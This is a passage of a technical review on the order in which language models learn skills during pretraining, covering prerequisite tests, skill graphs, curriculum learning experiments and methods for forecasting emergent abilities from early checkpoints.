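A model might have to learn to turn "run" into "running" before it can learn to turn "run" into "RUNNING". If gerunds are a "prerequisite" for capitalised gerunds, this could mean any of three things:

- **Order:** models usually acquire gerunds before capitalised gerunds.
- **Help:** training on gerunds makes a model learn capitalised gerunds sooner.
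- **Necessity:** a model can't learn capitalised gerunds unless it learns gerunds.

Checkpoints from an ordinary training run can show only the order in which a model learns skills. To show that learning gerunds helps with a later skill, researchers have to change how much the model trains on gerunds and keep everything else the same. To show that gerunds are necessary, they have to stop the model from learning them and then train it long enough to rule out a delay. A component can help without being necessary, since Minniti and colleagues' networks learned most composites before their components when the composites were much more common.

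### Why a composite can come late without a dependency

In the study of 91 tasks, models learned most composite tasks no earlier than their components. This order can arise even if neither component helped the model learn the other, because a composite gives the model more chances to make a mistake. If a model succeeds 80% of the time at forming a gerund and 80% of the time at capitalising it, and the errors are independent, it succeeds at both only 64% of the time. Each component then meets an 80% threshold, but the composite misses it.

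| Steps in the task | Accuracy if each step succeeds 80% of the time | Accuracy per step needed to reach 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 64% | 89% |
| 3 | 51% | 93% |
| 5 | 33% | 96% |

The resulting delay can be long enough to see between checkpoints. Suppose accuracy on every step follows the same S-shaped (logistic) curve and takes 20 billion tokens to rise from 10% to 90%. A two-step composite then reaches 80% about 3.4 billion tokens after its components do, and a five-step composite about 7.7 billion tokens after.

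Errors in the two steps are often not independent. If each step fails on 20 of 100 verbs, the composite can succeed on 80 when the steps fail on the same verbs, but on only 60 when they fail on different ones. Researchers should therefore test the steps and the composite on the same inputs, and compare the composite's accuracy with the share of inputs on which both steps succeed. If the two match at every checkpoint, the need for both steps to succeed explains the whole delay. If the composite's accuracy is lower, the model still has something else to learn, such as how to combine the steps. A gap of this kind would not show that practising the steps separately had helped.

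To test whether training on the component skills helped a model learn the composite skill, researchers have to change the training data. They could train several copies from the same initial weights, give each the same number of composite examples, and replace the component examples with unrelated text in some copies. If all the copies learn the composite skill at the same time, training on the components made no difference. This would be hard to do with gerunds, which are common in English text, but easier with invented skills.

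### Mathematical skills and the school curriculum

People who write school curricula try to put prerequisites first, so a curriculum provides an order of skills that is independent of any language model. *MathCAMPS* (Mishra, Poesia and colleagues, 2024) turned 44 standards from the US Common Core curriculum into a test with 4,900 problems. The standards range from comparing two numbers between 1 and 10 in kindergarten to solving pairs of linear equations in grade 8. For each standard, a formal grammar generated random problems with known answers, and GPT-4 turned them into word problems. GPT-4 then translated each one back into symbols without seeing the original, and Mishra and colleagues discarded any whose answer had changed. In a manual check, 97.7% of the problems that passed were faithful to the original.

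Mishra and colleagues ran this test on checkpoints of Pythia-12B. *From Next-Token to Mathematics* (2025), the later version of their paper, reports that mathematical skills emerge during pretraining in an order that correlates with the curriculum.

This is evidence only about order, and differences in difficulty could produce the same order. Tasks with higher final scores tend to pass an absolute threshold sooner, even if all tasks improve together. The finished models that Mishra and colleagues tested averaged 91% on grade 1 problems and 38% on grade 8 problems. Across the nine grade levels, the rank correlation between grade and average accuracy is about −0.88. Early-grade mathematics is probably also more common in web text.

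### A representation that forms before reliable answers

A prerequisite could also be something inside the model. For example, OLMo-2-7B comes to represent facts in a text by their order of mention before it can reliably answer questions about them. *The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (October 2026) tracks this change using texts such as "Alice eats the apple. Bob eats the pear." It measures how the model's internal state changes when the question switches from Alice to Bob, then swaps the two sentences and measures the change again. If the state identifies a fact by the person's name, the two changes should point in the same direction, with a cosine near 1. If it identifies the fact by its place in the text, they should point in opposite directions, with a cosine near −1, because swapping the sentences reverses the order of the facts.

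The cosine was 0.98 after 5 billion training tokens and had fallen to −0.61 by 42 billion, when the model still answered only about half of the questions correctly.

An intervention on the checkpoint at 210 billion tokens provides evidence that the model had begun to use this representation. Adding the average change from other texts to the model's state during a question about one fact made it give the answer for a different, chosen fact in 50.1% of cases. Adding a change measured in the same text did so in 56.8% of cases, which is about the highest rate one could expect.

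That experiment intervened on a saved model, not on its training. The only evidence that the representation came before reliable answers is ten checkpoints from one run, so we can't tell whether the model needed the representation to learn the task. A stronger test would be to prevent the representation from forming during training and check whether the answers still improve.

### Suppressing syntactic attention in BERT

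*Sudden Drops in the Loss* describes an experiment of this kind on grammar. To fill in the missing word in "builds ugly ___", BERT can use both the verb and the adjective. During training, some of its attention heads each come to specialise in one grammatical relation, such as that between a verb and its object. The paper calls this pattern syntactic attention structure. The researchers measured it by choosing the best head for each relation and counting how often its strongest attention linked a word to the word it depends on.

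In three runs with different seeds, this score jumped abruptly and then levelled off. Accuracy on BLiMP, a benchmark of minimal pairs, began to rise sharply soon afterwards. Both changes happened during a steep drop in the loss, between about steps 20,000 and 30,000. The jumps remained when the researchers replaced the all-or-nothing scores with continuous ones. However, among 25 published BERT models with different seeds, those with more syntactic attention weren't better at grammar, so the observational evidence was mixed.

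The researchers then intervened by adding a term to the loss,

L = L₀ + λ Σ γ(x, y),

where L₀ is the usual loss and the sum runs over pairs of grammatically related words. The score γ(x, y) adds the highest attention weight that any head gives from x to y to the highest that any head gives from y to x. A positive λ suppresses syntactic attention and a negative λ promotes it.

| Syntactic attention | Loss at step 100,000 | BLiMP at step 100,000 | Loss at step 300,000 | BLiMP at step 300,000 |
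|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.77 | 74% | 1.55 | 75% |
| Promoted throughout | 2.39 | 74% | 2.17 | 77% |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 67% | 1.76 | 62% |
| Suppressed for 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% | 1.55 | 76% |

(The figures are averages over three seeds. The paper equates 100,000 steps with about 13 million tokens, but its batch size implies 13 billion.)

When the researchers permanently suppressed syntactic attention, the sharp rise in grammatical accuracy never came, and another 200,000 steps of training did not make up for it. A high loss alone doesn't explain this, because the models with promoted syntactic attention had an even higher loss but normal BLiMP scores. When the researchers shifted the time at which syntactic attention appeared, the rise in grammatical accuracy still came after it. These results are good evidence that the attention pattern, or something closely tied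 to it, helps BERT learn grammar.

The evidence for strict necessity is weaker. The suppressed models still scored above the 50% expected from guessing, and the researchers acknowledge that BERT eventually found other ways to represent some of the abilities. On GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks that the models were further trained on, the suppressed models had almost caught up by step 300,000, scoring 73% compared with 74%.

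The penalty may have affected more than syntax. Grammatically related words are often close together, and the suppressed models attended less to nearby words in general. A useful control would penalise attention between grammatically unrelated words at the same distances.

While the penalty suppressed syntactic attention, the models found an alternative strategy at around step 6,000, which seems to rely more on distant words. When the researchers instead lifted the penalty at step 3,000, syntactic attention appeared sooner and more strongly than usual. The loss was also slightly lower at step 100,000, but this advantage had disappeared by step 300,000. The researchers suggest that the models had learned useful word associations while syntactic attention was suppressed.

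If the penalty stayed on well past step 6,000, syntactic attention never jumped, even after the researchers lifted the penalty. Lifting it while the alternative strategy was forming produced the worst models. The order in which a model learns two strategies can therefore matter because they compete, as well as because one needs the other.

### Skill graphs

Chen, Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Skill-it! A Data-Driven Skills Framework for Understanding and Training Language Models*, tested whether training on one skill helps a model learn another. They represent the results as a graph, where an edge from skill A to skill B means that a model trained on equal parts of A and B needs no more data in total to learn B than a model trained on B alone. Training on A therefore has to make up for seeing half as many examples of B.

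The thorough way to find the edges is to train a separate model on each skill and each pair of skills, all for the same number of steps, which takes 276 runs for 23 skills. There is an edge from A to B if the loss on B is lower after training on the pair than after training on B alone. A faster method needs only 23 shorter runs, one for each skill, and adds an edge from A to B if training on A lowers the loss on B at all. This test is weaker because it doesn't compare the result with training on B.

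| Target skill | Skills added in equal parts | Effect compared with training on the target alone |
|---|---|---|
| Third variable in a chain of reasoning | first and second variables | same loss in 36% fewer steps |
| Ones digit of a sum | tens digit | same loss in 32% fewer steps |
| Writing questions in Spanish | writing questions in English, answering questions in both languages | 4.1% lower loss |
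| Identifying the stance of a text | matching texts | 11% lower loss |

In the chain task, the model might read that r is 1, y is the opposite of r, and b is the opposite of y, and then have to give the value of b. Each step of training on the mixture included only a third as many questions about the third variable as training on those questions alone, so the model learned to answer them from about 21% as many examples as it needed without the other questions.

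In addition, practising the ones and tens digits together helped the model learn the ones digit, even though the ones digit of a sum can be worked out without the tens digit. An edge is therefore not a logical prerequisite. It also isn't evidence that the model needs one skill to learn the other, since the model reached the same loss when it trained on the ones digit alone.

The edges also depend on how researchers divide the data into skills. When Chen and colleagues divided Alpaca, a set of instructions, by instruction type, they found 97% of all possible edges. Almost every "skill" helped every other, so there was no useful order. They found 4% when they divided a collection of legal text by source, and 43% when they divided Natural Instructions, a collection of language tasks, by task category.

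Their sampling method, Skill-it, uses the graph to decide what the model should train on next. In simplified form, it gives skill i a share of the data proportional to

exp(η Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ Lⱼ),

where Aᵢⱼ is the strength of the edge from i to j, Lⱼ is the current loss on skill j, and η controls how strongly the shares respond. (The full method adds up the losses from several recent rounds.) Suppose η is 0.5, each of two skills helps itself with a strength of 1, and A helps B with a strength of 0.5. If both losses are 2, A gets 62% of the data. Once the loss on A has fallen to 0.1, its share drops to 39%.

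On the chain task, a 125-million-parameter model trained this way reached 99.4% accuracy, about 36 points higher than with random sampling. But some skills were rarer than others in the training set, which put random sampling at a disadvantage. Sampling every skill equally, in no particular order, also greatly reduced the loss on all of them, though more slowly. Much of the gain therefore seems to come from balancing the skills.

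The gains on natural text were smaller or gave weaker evidence about order. On Natural Instructions, Skill-it's loss was 3.2% lower than with random sampling. A 3-billion-parameter model did better on standard tests after 1 billion extra tokens of a Skill-it mixture than after 3 billion tokens drawn equally from each source. The proportions in that mixture never changed, so the result supports the choice of mixture but doesn't show that order mattered. These models had also already been pretrained and may have had many basic skills from the start.

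### Independent skills, prerequisites and competition

The main alternative to a prerequisite graph is the quantization model of Michaud and colleagues, which treats knowledge as a list of indivisible skills, or quanta, that a language model has either learned or not. In its basic form, each prediction depends on at most one skill, and the frequency of the k-th most common skill is proportional to k^(−(α+1)). If learning time is inversely proportional to frequency, the k-th skill takes k^(α+1) times as long to learn as the first. Michaud and colleagues estimated α = 0.083 from the losses of different-sized Pythia models, so the tenth skill would take 12 times as long as the first, and the hundredth 147 times as long. The quantization model assumes that learning one skill has no effect on any other, though Michaud and colleagues concede that it could make more sense to place the skills in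 a "hierarchical dependency graph".

Unrelated skills can also look as if one depends on the other. In *Physics of Skill Learning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a small network on two independent parity tasks, one ten times as frequent as the other. The network began to learn the rarer task quickly only after it had finished learning the common one. The rarer task took only about twice as long to learn, although the difference in frequency would suggest ten times as long.

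Liu and colleagues explain this as competition for updates. They use a simplified version of the Adam optimiser that moves every weight by the same amount and uses the gradient only to choose the direction. If the common task pushes a weight up with a strength of 10 and the rare task pushes it down with a strength of 1, the weight moves up by the same amount as it would without the rare task. Once the network has learned the common task, that push disappears and the rare task determines the direction. Under plain gradient descent, the weight moves in proportion to the sum of the two pushes, so the rare task always has some influence.

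All three accounts can predict that a common skill A comes before a rare skill B, but they differ on how changes in the data should affect when the model learns B. The table gives the step at which a model would learn B in a simplified example. In the first two accounts, a skill takes 100 steps divided by its share of the examples, and the model must finish learning any prerequisite before it starts on B. Under competition, the model learns one skill at a time, from most to least common, and each takes 1,000 steps.

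| Training data | Independent skills | A is necessary for B | A and B compete |
|---|---|---|---|
| A in 10% of examples, B in 1% | 10,000 | 11,000 | 2,000 |
| A in 1% of examples, B in 10% | 1,000 | 11,000 | 1,000 |
| No examples of A, B in 1% | 10,000 | never | 1,000 |

Removing A is the most informative change, because B then appears at the same time if the two are independent, never if B depends on A, or sooner if they compete. Suppressing syntactic attention in BERT hurt the model's grammar, which fits dependence, but made the alternative strategy appear earlier, which fits competition. Strict independence predicts neither result and is also hard to reconcile with the edges that Chen and colleagues found.

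Treating skills as independent may still be a reasonable approximation when a model learns many unrelated ones. Liu and colleagues trained networks on 500 parity tasks and measured how quickly the total loss fell. With the best-performing Adam settings, it fell at a rate between those predicted for independent skills and for skills learned strictly one at a time. The tasks were designed without prerequisites, so the result can't show how much prerequisites matter in natural text.

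## What reordering the training data does to the order of learning

Developers normally shuffle a model's training text, so the mixture of easy and hard material stays about the same throughout training. A curriculum is a deliberate ordering of the data, usually from easy to hard. Researchers mostly use curricula to make training more efficient, but they can also use them to test explanations of the order of learning. If a model acquires skills in the same order after the data are rearranged, that order doesn't merely reflect what the model saw first.

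Changing the random seed is a mild test of reordering because it shuffles the training text differently. Small Pythia models trained with different seeds mostly learn the same things at about the same points in training. A curriculum changes the order much more, but the results can be trivial. A model that gets no Python code until halfway through training will learn Python late, whatever else determines the order. The informative cases are skills whose examples are available throughout training. Researchers also need to compare when models acquire these skills, but most studies of curricula report only final scores or average accuracy.

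### Early results on small corpora

In *Curriculum Learning for Language Modeling*, Campos (2021) trained ELMo, an older recurrent language model, on two collections of Wikipedia articles, one with about 2.5 million tokens and the other with about 104 million. Each piece of text had a difficulty between 0 and 1, and the model could train only on text below its "competence", which rose by a fixed amount at every step. On the larger corpus, competence started at 0.001 and rose by 0.00001 per step. The model therefore trained only on the easiest tenth of the text for the first 9,900 steps, and the full corpus became available only after 99,900 steps.

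Campos tried six linguistic measures of difficulty, such as sentence length and word rarity. Campos also ran two controls, one that assigned difficulty at random and one that made all the text available from the start. The table shows average scores on the GLUE tasks.

| Training | Small corpus | Large corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Original method | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| New sampling method, all text from the start | 0.62 | 0.66 |
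| Random difficulties | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Six linguistic measures | 0.61 to 0.63 | 0.64 to 0.66 |

(The results for the small corpus include a second, unexplained entry of 0.53 for sentence length.)

Most of the gain on the small corpus appeared even without a curriculum, so it probably came from the new way of sampling text. With that method, however, perplexity on the small corpus worsened from 151 to 770 when all the text was available from the start, and it was higher still with random difficulties. Campos suspects the cause was a shifted sampling distribution and badly chosen settings. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about whether order matters.

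The BabyLM challenges, competitions to train models on no more than about 100 million words, provide a broader sample of attempts. According to *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025), the first received 31 papers and 162 models. Curriculum learning was the most popular approach, used by 13 teams, but it mostly did not improve results consistently, although one curriculum-trained model did well. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) credits the progress in the next round to changes in architecture, training objective and dataset construction.

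These curricula mostly relied on people's ideas of what is easy. *Influence-driven Curriculum Learning for Pre-training on Limited Data* (2025) instead ordered examples by their estimated influence on the model's training. Its best results beat random order by 12.42 percentage points for RoBERTa models and 4.62 for Llama models. The paper suggests the gains may come from training dynamics rather than any resemblance to how children learn.

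### Sorting all of Pythia's training data

In *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, Elgaar and Amiri (2026) tested curricula on far more text. They trained Pythia models with 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters on 300 billion tokens, using the same 2,048-token samples in four orders. One order was random, and each of the others sorted the samples from lowest to highest score on a different linguistic measure. At 1 billion parameters, they had the resources to run only the random order and the one sorted by verb variation.

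| Curriculum | Score of a sample | Typical early samples | Typical late samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age of acquisition | average age at which people learn its words | dialogue, code, tables of numbers | specialised academic text |
| Word frequency | average log frequency of its words | code, web addresses, rare technical terms | text made of common words, repetitive strings |
| Verb variation | number of different verbs / √(number of verbs) | markup, lists, code | lists of verbs |

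A sample with 100 verbs, 40 of them different, has a verb variation of 40/√100, or 4.

The frequency curriculum starts with samples whose words are rare in English. Samples with low scores tended to have lower losses in trained models, even though rare words might seem harder to learn. The correlation between score and loss averaged 0.76 for verb variation, 0.73 for frequency and 0.62 for age of acquisition. Code, for example, uses few ordinary English words but is often easy to predict. Words missing from the frequency and age lists could also count as zero, which pushed code and foreign text towards the beginning. Because the frequency curriculum ranks samples by how common their words are in English, it doesn't test whether models learn frequent patterns first.

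### Phases inferred from the weights

To compare the training runs, Elgaar and Amiri used a hidden Markov model. This is a statistical model of a process that passes through a few hidden states, each of which produces a characteristic range of measurements. If zₜ is the state at checkpoint t and xₜ the measurements there, the probability of a whole run is

P(z₁) P(x₁ | z₁) × Π P(zₜ | zₜ₋₁) P(xₜ | zₜ),

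where the product runs over all later checkpoints. The fitting procedure looks for the states and transition probabilities that make the measurements most likely.

Suppose the only measurement is the average size of the weights, and it is 1.0, 1.1, 1.0, 2.9, 3.1 and 3.0 at a run's six checkpoints. The fitted model would have one state centred near 1 and another near 3. A second run with 1.0, 1.1, 2.9, 3.0, 3.1 and 3.0 passes through the same states in the same order, but leaves the first state one checkpoint sooner.

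Elgaar and Amiri fitted one hidden Markov model to all four data orders together, using three seeds per order, but only for the 14-million-parameter models. They used 14 measurements, all computed from the weights, including the average norm of the weight matrices, the mean and variance of the individual weights and biases, and summaries of the matrices' singular values. Standard criteria that balance fit against the number of states favoured five states.

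Models went through the same sequence of phases under all four orders. Those trained on the frequency curriculum spent more time in the second phase, while those trained on the age and verb curricula spent more time in the third. Elgaar and Amiri conclude that curricula changed what the models saw during each phase and how long they stayed there, without creating new phases.

The method makes a shared sequence somewhat likely, because all the runs must use the same five states. A phase specific to one curriculum could appear only if it were distinct enough to be assigned its own state. The runs also shared an architecture, an optimiser and a learning-rate schedule, which could make the weights grow through similar stages even if the models were learning different things.

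A training phase inferred from a model's weights doesn't show which skills the model has. Two models could have weights of similar size and spread even if only one can form plurals. The result is compatible with a stable order of skills, but Elgaar and Amiri did not rank skills by when their models acquired them under each curriculum.

### Where sorting helped small models

Elgaar and Amiri also measured the gradient noise scale,

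B = tr(Σ) / |G|²,

where G is the average gradient and tr(Σ) is the total variance of the gradients around it. A high value means that different batches push the weights in less consistent directions. In the models with 14 to 70 million parameters, training in random order often had a higher noise scale than training with a curriculum, particularly late in the run. The difference was smaller and less consistent in larger models.

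A second measure tracked the output matrix. In a small model, this matrix has too few dimensions to represent all the distributions that language requires, and late in training its singular values can become concentrated in a few directions. Elgaar and Amiri measured this concentration as

H = Σ pᵢ ln(r pᵢ),

where r is the number of singular values and pᵢ is each one's share of their sum. With two equal singular values, H is 0. If one has 90% of the sum, H is 0.37.

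In models of up to 160 million parameters trained on randomly ordered data, this measure rose sharply late in training, and their losses got worse at about the same time. Models trained with the curricula had no such spike. The orders had looked similar after 10 to 60 billion tokens, so shorter experiments would have missed the difference. It had largely disappeared at 410 million parameters, and the curricula had no large advantage at 1 billion.

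The effects on grammar were mixed. The table shows final accuracy on two of the BLiMP contrasts with the clearest differences.

| Contrast and order | 14M | 31M | 70M | 160M | 410M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about an object, verb variation | 54.6% | 74.2% | 77.5% | 76.2% | 82.2% |
| Questions about an object, random | 42.4% | 55.5% | 63.9% | 75.0% | 83.7% |
| Superlative quantifiers, frequency | 35.5% | 62.6% | 43.8% | 80.5% | 89.1% |
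| Superlative quantifiers, random | 61.9% | 63.1% | 75.5% | 95.3% | 85.6% |

Sorting by verb variation raised accuracy on the first contrast by about 9 points on average, but gave no benefit at 410 million parameters. Elgaar and Amiri suggest that early exposure to varied verbs may have helped. On superlative quantifiers ("at most", "at least"), the frequency curriculum was 14 points worse than random order on average, which they suggest is because it started with too much code and too little ordinary language. But in their full results, the verb and age curricula were also worse than random order on this contrast, by 13 and 9 points, so the explanation can't be specific to sorting by frequency. Elgaar and Amiri selected these contrasts because results differed between orders, and some of those differences will be due to chance.

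As a control, Elgaar and Amiri trained a 31-million-parameter model with the verb-variation order reversed. Its average accuracy on eight benchmarks was lower than with the original order for most of training, and the late advantage disappeared. But the concentration in its output matrix still ended well below that of the model trained in random order, so sorting in either direction seemed to prevent much of the late concentration.

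Reversing the order doesn't isolate the effect of difficulty, because sorting also changed the mix of sources over the course of training. The frequency curriculum had more text from GitHub and Stack Exchange early on, more medical abstracts in the middle, and more web pages late. A model trained this way could do better or worse on English grammar because of how recently it had trained on ordinary prose. Elgaar and Amiri propose sorting samples within each source, so that the mix stays constant.

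### Curricula in larger models

Zhang, Mohamed and colleagues (2025) report more encouraging results in *Beyond Random Sampling*. They trained over 200 models on English web text, mostly with half a billion parameters and 10 billion tokens, and tested a few settings at 1 and 3 billion parameters. Their measures of difficulty included vocabulary diversity, readability, length, and how much a text can be compressed.

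With strict sorting, most curricula were ahead of random order until about 4 billion tokens, after which the gap narrowed. Sorting by vocabulary diversity reached a best score 1.8% above the baseline's in 17.9% fewer steps. Only the readability curriculum started behind random order, and it caught up steadily. Higher readability scores mean easier text, so if the data was sorted by ascending score, as the paper describes for difficulty in general, the model started with the hardest text.

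Zhang and colleagues also varied the pacing, which is how much of the training each difficulty level gets. They divided the text into ten groups. Linear pacing gave each group a tenth of the tokens, quadratic pacing gave more to the hard groups, and inverse quadratic pacing gave more to the easy ones. Under the last schedule, group i (counting from 0) gets a share of

(10 − i)² / 385,

which is 26% for the easiest group and 0.3% for the hardest. Depending on the measure of difficulty, the better schedules matched the baseline's performance, or came within 0.5% of it, in about 30% to 45% fewer steps.

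Unequal pacing changes both which text the model sees and the order in which it sees it. Even with strict sorting, a model's best checkpoint may come before it has reached the hardest text. To separate selection from order, Zhang and colleagues shuffled the text that some of their models had used up to their best checkpoints and trained new models on it. These models did better than the random baseline but worse than the models trained on the same text in order. Selection therefore explains part of the gain, and order seems to explain the rest.

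A curriculum was most useful as a warm-up. Models that started with text sorted by vocabulary diversity and then trained on shuffled text scored up to 3.5% above the baseline. In a longer run of 100 billion tokens, the gain was about 3.1%. In *TinyHelen's First Curriculum*, Yang, Kindratenko and Zhai (2025) trained models with up to 14 million parameters on simplified text. They found that a curriculum that chose new examples by the model's own perplexity reduced both the number of steps and the amount of data needed.

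These results show that data order can change how fast a model learns, but average benchmark scores don't measure the order in which it learns skills. A model that acquires ten skills in the same order but 30% sooner will have a better average throughout training.

Large developers already change the data during training. Elgaar and Amiri cite Llama 3, whose developers adjusted the mixture during the run, and the late training stages of OLMo 2 and Olmo 3. These schedules are loosely curricula, but they change the proportions of different kinds of text as well as the order. To measure the effect of order alone, developers would have to train a second model on the same documents in shuffled order.

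Training in strict stages can also cause forgetting. *CurLL* describes a synthetic dataset of 23.4 billion tokens modelled on children's development from ages 5 to 10. The paper compares a 135-million-parameter model trained on five stages in sequence with models trained on the stages separately or all together, and reports trade-offs between keeping old skills and transferring them to new ones.

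### Logic before language

Another way to change the order is to train on something other than natural language first. Cheng and colleagues trained four models on educational web text. Three had first trained on logical derivations, simple algorithms or nested brackets, and the fourth, the baseline, had not.

The researchers built the derivations from 247 rules of logic, such as the rule that Q follows from "P implies Q" and P. A program started from a conclusion and worked backwards for up to ten steps to find premises that would support it. The logic model had to predict the next step from the premises, the steps so far and the conclusion. Each derivation appeared in several versions with different symbols, so that the model couldn't rely on particular letters. Before moving on to text, the researchers kept the Transformer layers but replaced the token embeddings and output matrix with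 random ones, because text has a different vocabulary.

All four models reached about 80% on BLiMP within 10 to 25 billion tokens of text and then levelled off. Their final perplexities were also nearly the same, at 11.07 for the logic model and 11.18 for the baseline, which had no prior training. The models differed more on the 17 tasks that Cheng and colleagues took from Liu and colleagues' collection, where the logic model finished with an average accuracy of 87.4%, compared with 77.3% for the baseline. The logic model's gains were clearest in forming words, reading comprehension and composite tasks.

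Cheng and colleagues report that the logic model reached an average of 80% after 36 billion fewer tokens than the baseline. Yet the baseline finished below 80%, so it must have passed that level and fallen back. This suggests the average fluctuates by several points, partly because one of the 17 tasks has a single question and two have only six each. If every task counts equally, the answer to that single question moves the average by 5.9 points, which is more than half the final gap between the two models.

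The order in which the models learned tasks changed less than the speed. The rank correlation between the logic model's order and the baseline's was 0.80 across 14 tasks. With so few tasks, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.46 to 0.94, so the true agreement could be anywhere from fairly modest to nearly complete.

Each condition had only one full run, so nobody knows how much two baselines with different seeds would disagree. If their correlation were also about 0.80, prior training on logic would have changed only the timing, whereas a correlation of 0.95 would mean it had changed the order too. The evidence so far weakly favours a change mostly in timing.

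### Two readings of a curriculum that makes little difference

When a curriculum has little effect, the order of learning may be intrinsic to the learner. Gradient descent would then pick up strong patterns first, and the model would learn other skills only when it was ready for them, whatever the order of the data. Alternatively, shuffled text may already work as a curriculum because it offers easy material at every step. A model could learn from what it can use and get little from the rest until later.

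The second reading is certainly correct about the supply of easy material. A Pythia batch contains 1,024 samples, so a shuffled batch includes about ten from the easiest 1% of the corpus. The chance that it contains none is about 1 in 30,000.

Withholding easy text could distinguish between the two readings. If the order of learning is intrinsic, a model that starts with hard text should still acquire its skills in the usual sequence, though perhaps more slowly, but if the order depends on the supply of easy text, the sequence should change. Elgaar and Amiri's reversed curriculum lowered accuracy, so the order of the data can matter, but they didn't measure whether it changed the sequence in which skills appeared.

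One of Zhang and colleagues' experiments fits the second reading. They trained models on all ten difficulty groups in order, then repeated the sequence with new text, for ten cycles of 1 billion tokens. The models therefore saw both easy and hard text regularly, much as with shuffling, and most did about as well as the random baseline or slightly worse. But ordering the text by compression or length still gave a consistent advantage, so the supply of easy text can't be the whole explanation.

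The similar order after training on logic fits the first reading better, since that model began its language training in a different state. However, all of Cheng and colleagues' models then trained on the same kind of educational text, which could also explain the similarity. Both readings could be true. The learner may determine which patterns it can use at a given point, while shuffling ensures that examples of them are available.

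A null result may also mean that the curriculum sorted text by the wrong property. Age of acquisition reflects when people learn words, and models learn them in a very different order from children. A schedule can make a clear difference when researchers know exactly what the model has to learn, as with invented biographies. Ordered sampling from a skill graph also helped, although much of the gain seems to have come from balancing the skills.

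Sorting whole samples is also a poor way to withhold simple patterns. A large batch of difficult articles still contains "the" thousands of times, and "of the" appears almost as reliably. Sorting therefore can't make a model learn word pairs without also giving it word frequencies. It can change which words are common early in training, but researchers would have to construct text in which all words are equally common to remove the advantage of single-word frequencies altogether.

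## Predicting late skills from early checkpoints

Researchers could use an early checkpoint to forecast which skill a model will acquire next, when it will acquire it, or how well it will eventually perform it. A stable order of acquisition helps only with the first of these forecasts. If earlier models learned plurals, then translation, then three-step arithmetic, a new model that can form plurals but can't translate will probably learn translation next. The order doesn't indicate whether this will take 10 billion tokens or 100 billion, or whether translation accuracy will end up at 60% or 95%.

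Most tests of forecasting methods use finished training runs. Researchers set aside the later checkpoints or the larger models, make a prediction from the rest, and compare the two. This is weaker evidence than a forecast made in advance, because the researchers can adjust the method until it fits the known outcome. (The predictions from function vectors in the study of 91 tasks weren't forecasts even in this sense, since they used other tasks' scores from the same checkpoints.)

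| Method | Input | Output | Made before the outcome was known? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss threshold | a model's loss, and the loss at which earlier models acquired the skill | when the skill will appear | no |
| Fine-tuning | weak checkpoints, fine-tuned on varying amounts of task data | the loss at which the skill will appear | one forecast, which the researchers could not check |
| Geometric precursor | the effective dimension of internal states | a sign that a skill may appear later | no |
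| Circuit precursor | the strength of previous-token heads | the step at which copying will appear | yes in small artificial experiments, no in Pythia and OLMo |

### Loss thresholds

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* describes models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters that were trained on up to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese and tested on twelve benchmarks about every 43 billion tokens. Scores improved from the start on eight benchmarks, including trivia and reading comprehension. The other four were MMLU and C-Eval, which are collections of exam questions, and English and Chinese versions of GSM8K, a set of math word problems. All three models stayed near chance on these four until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to improve.

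To turn such a threshold into a forecast, researchers can extrapolate a new model's loss curve to the point where it reaches 2.2. Suppose the loss after D billion tokens is

L(D) = 1.7 + 2D^(−0.3).

The loss reaches 2.2 after about 102 billion tokens. The skill will appear after 55 billion tokens if the true threshold is 2.3, and after 214 billion if it is 2.1. Because the loss falls slowly, an error of 0.1 in the threshold changes the predicted token count by a factor of about two.

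The threshold can only be measured in models that already have the skill. The researchers found the threshold of 2.2 after their models had crossed it, so they did not predict it. They also don't claim that further thresholds exist at lower losses. The value depends on the training text and the tokenizer, so another developer can't simply reuse it.

Models of different sizes may not acquire a skill at the same loss, even when trained on the same data. Daniels and colleagues found that small models trained on time series generally acquired each form of recall at a similar loss regardless of size, but in one experiment the smallest model learned to predict the first value after a label at a loss about 0.02 higher than the others. Rare skills may be a bigger problem, because Huang and colleagues' smaller OLMo models stopped improving on a rare injected task that the larger ones continued to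 learn.

### Fine-tuning weaker checkpoints

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, tried to estimate a threshold from models that had not yet reached it. They found that models leave chance at a higher loss, and so at an earlier stage, if they have been fine-tuned on examples of the task. The more examples there are, the larger the shift. Snell and colleagues described a model's score as

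score = A × max(E(D) − L, 0) + B, with E(D) = k(log D)^α + C,

where L is the pretraining loss, D is the number of fine-tuning examples, E(D) is the loss at which improvement begins, and the other letters are constants fitted to the data.

Suppose improvement begins at a loss of 2.42 with 6,000 examples, 2.28 with 600 and 2.15 with 60. If α is 1, each tenfold reduction in examples lowers the threshold by about 0.14. A model that gets only six examples in its prompt, with no fine-tuning, should therefore start to improve at a loss of about 2.01.

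Snell and colleagues fitted the formula to checkpoints of a 3-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA model that were at or near chance on four benchmarks. They compared its predictions with the results of the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models. All four predictions were within 0.1 nats of the observed threshold. They also left out later checkpoints to measure how far ahead the method could predict.

| Benchmark | Compute at which the skill appeared, relative to the most compute used for the prediction |
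|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K (mathematical word problems) | 3.9 times |
| CoLA (judging whether sentences are grammatical) | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 1.9 times |

Snell and colleagues predicted results that were already known, and they compared alternative formulas on the same four benchmarks. On GSM8K, a prediction from an intermediate number of checkpoints failed, although predictions from fewer and from more checkpoints succeeded. They count an error of 0.1 nats as a success, but with the loss curve in the earlier example, that error would mean the skill arrives after half or twice as many tokens as predicted.

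Snell and colleagues made one real forecast, about a programming benchmark called APPS. The LLaMA 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters all solved less than 0.2% of its problems. Snell and colleagues predicted that scores would start to rise once the loss was about 0.15 nats lower than the 70-billion-parameter model's. They estimated that a model would need roughly 325 billion parameters (range 250 to 500 billion) to reach that loss. They had no larger LLaMA 2 model to check this against.

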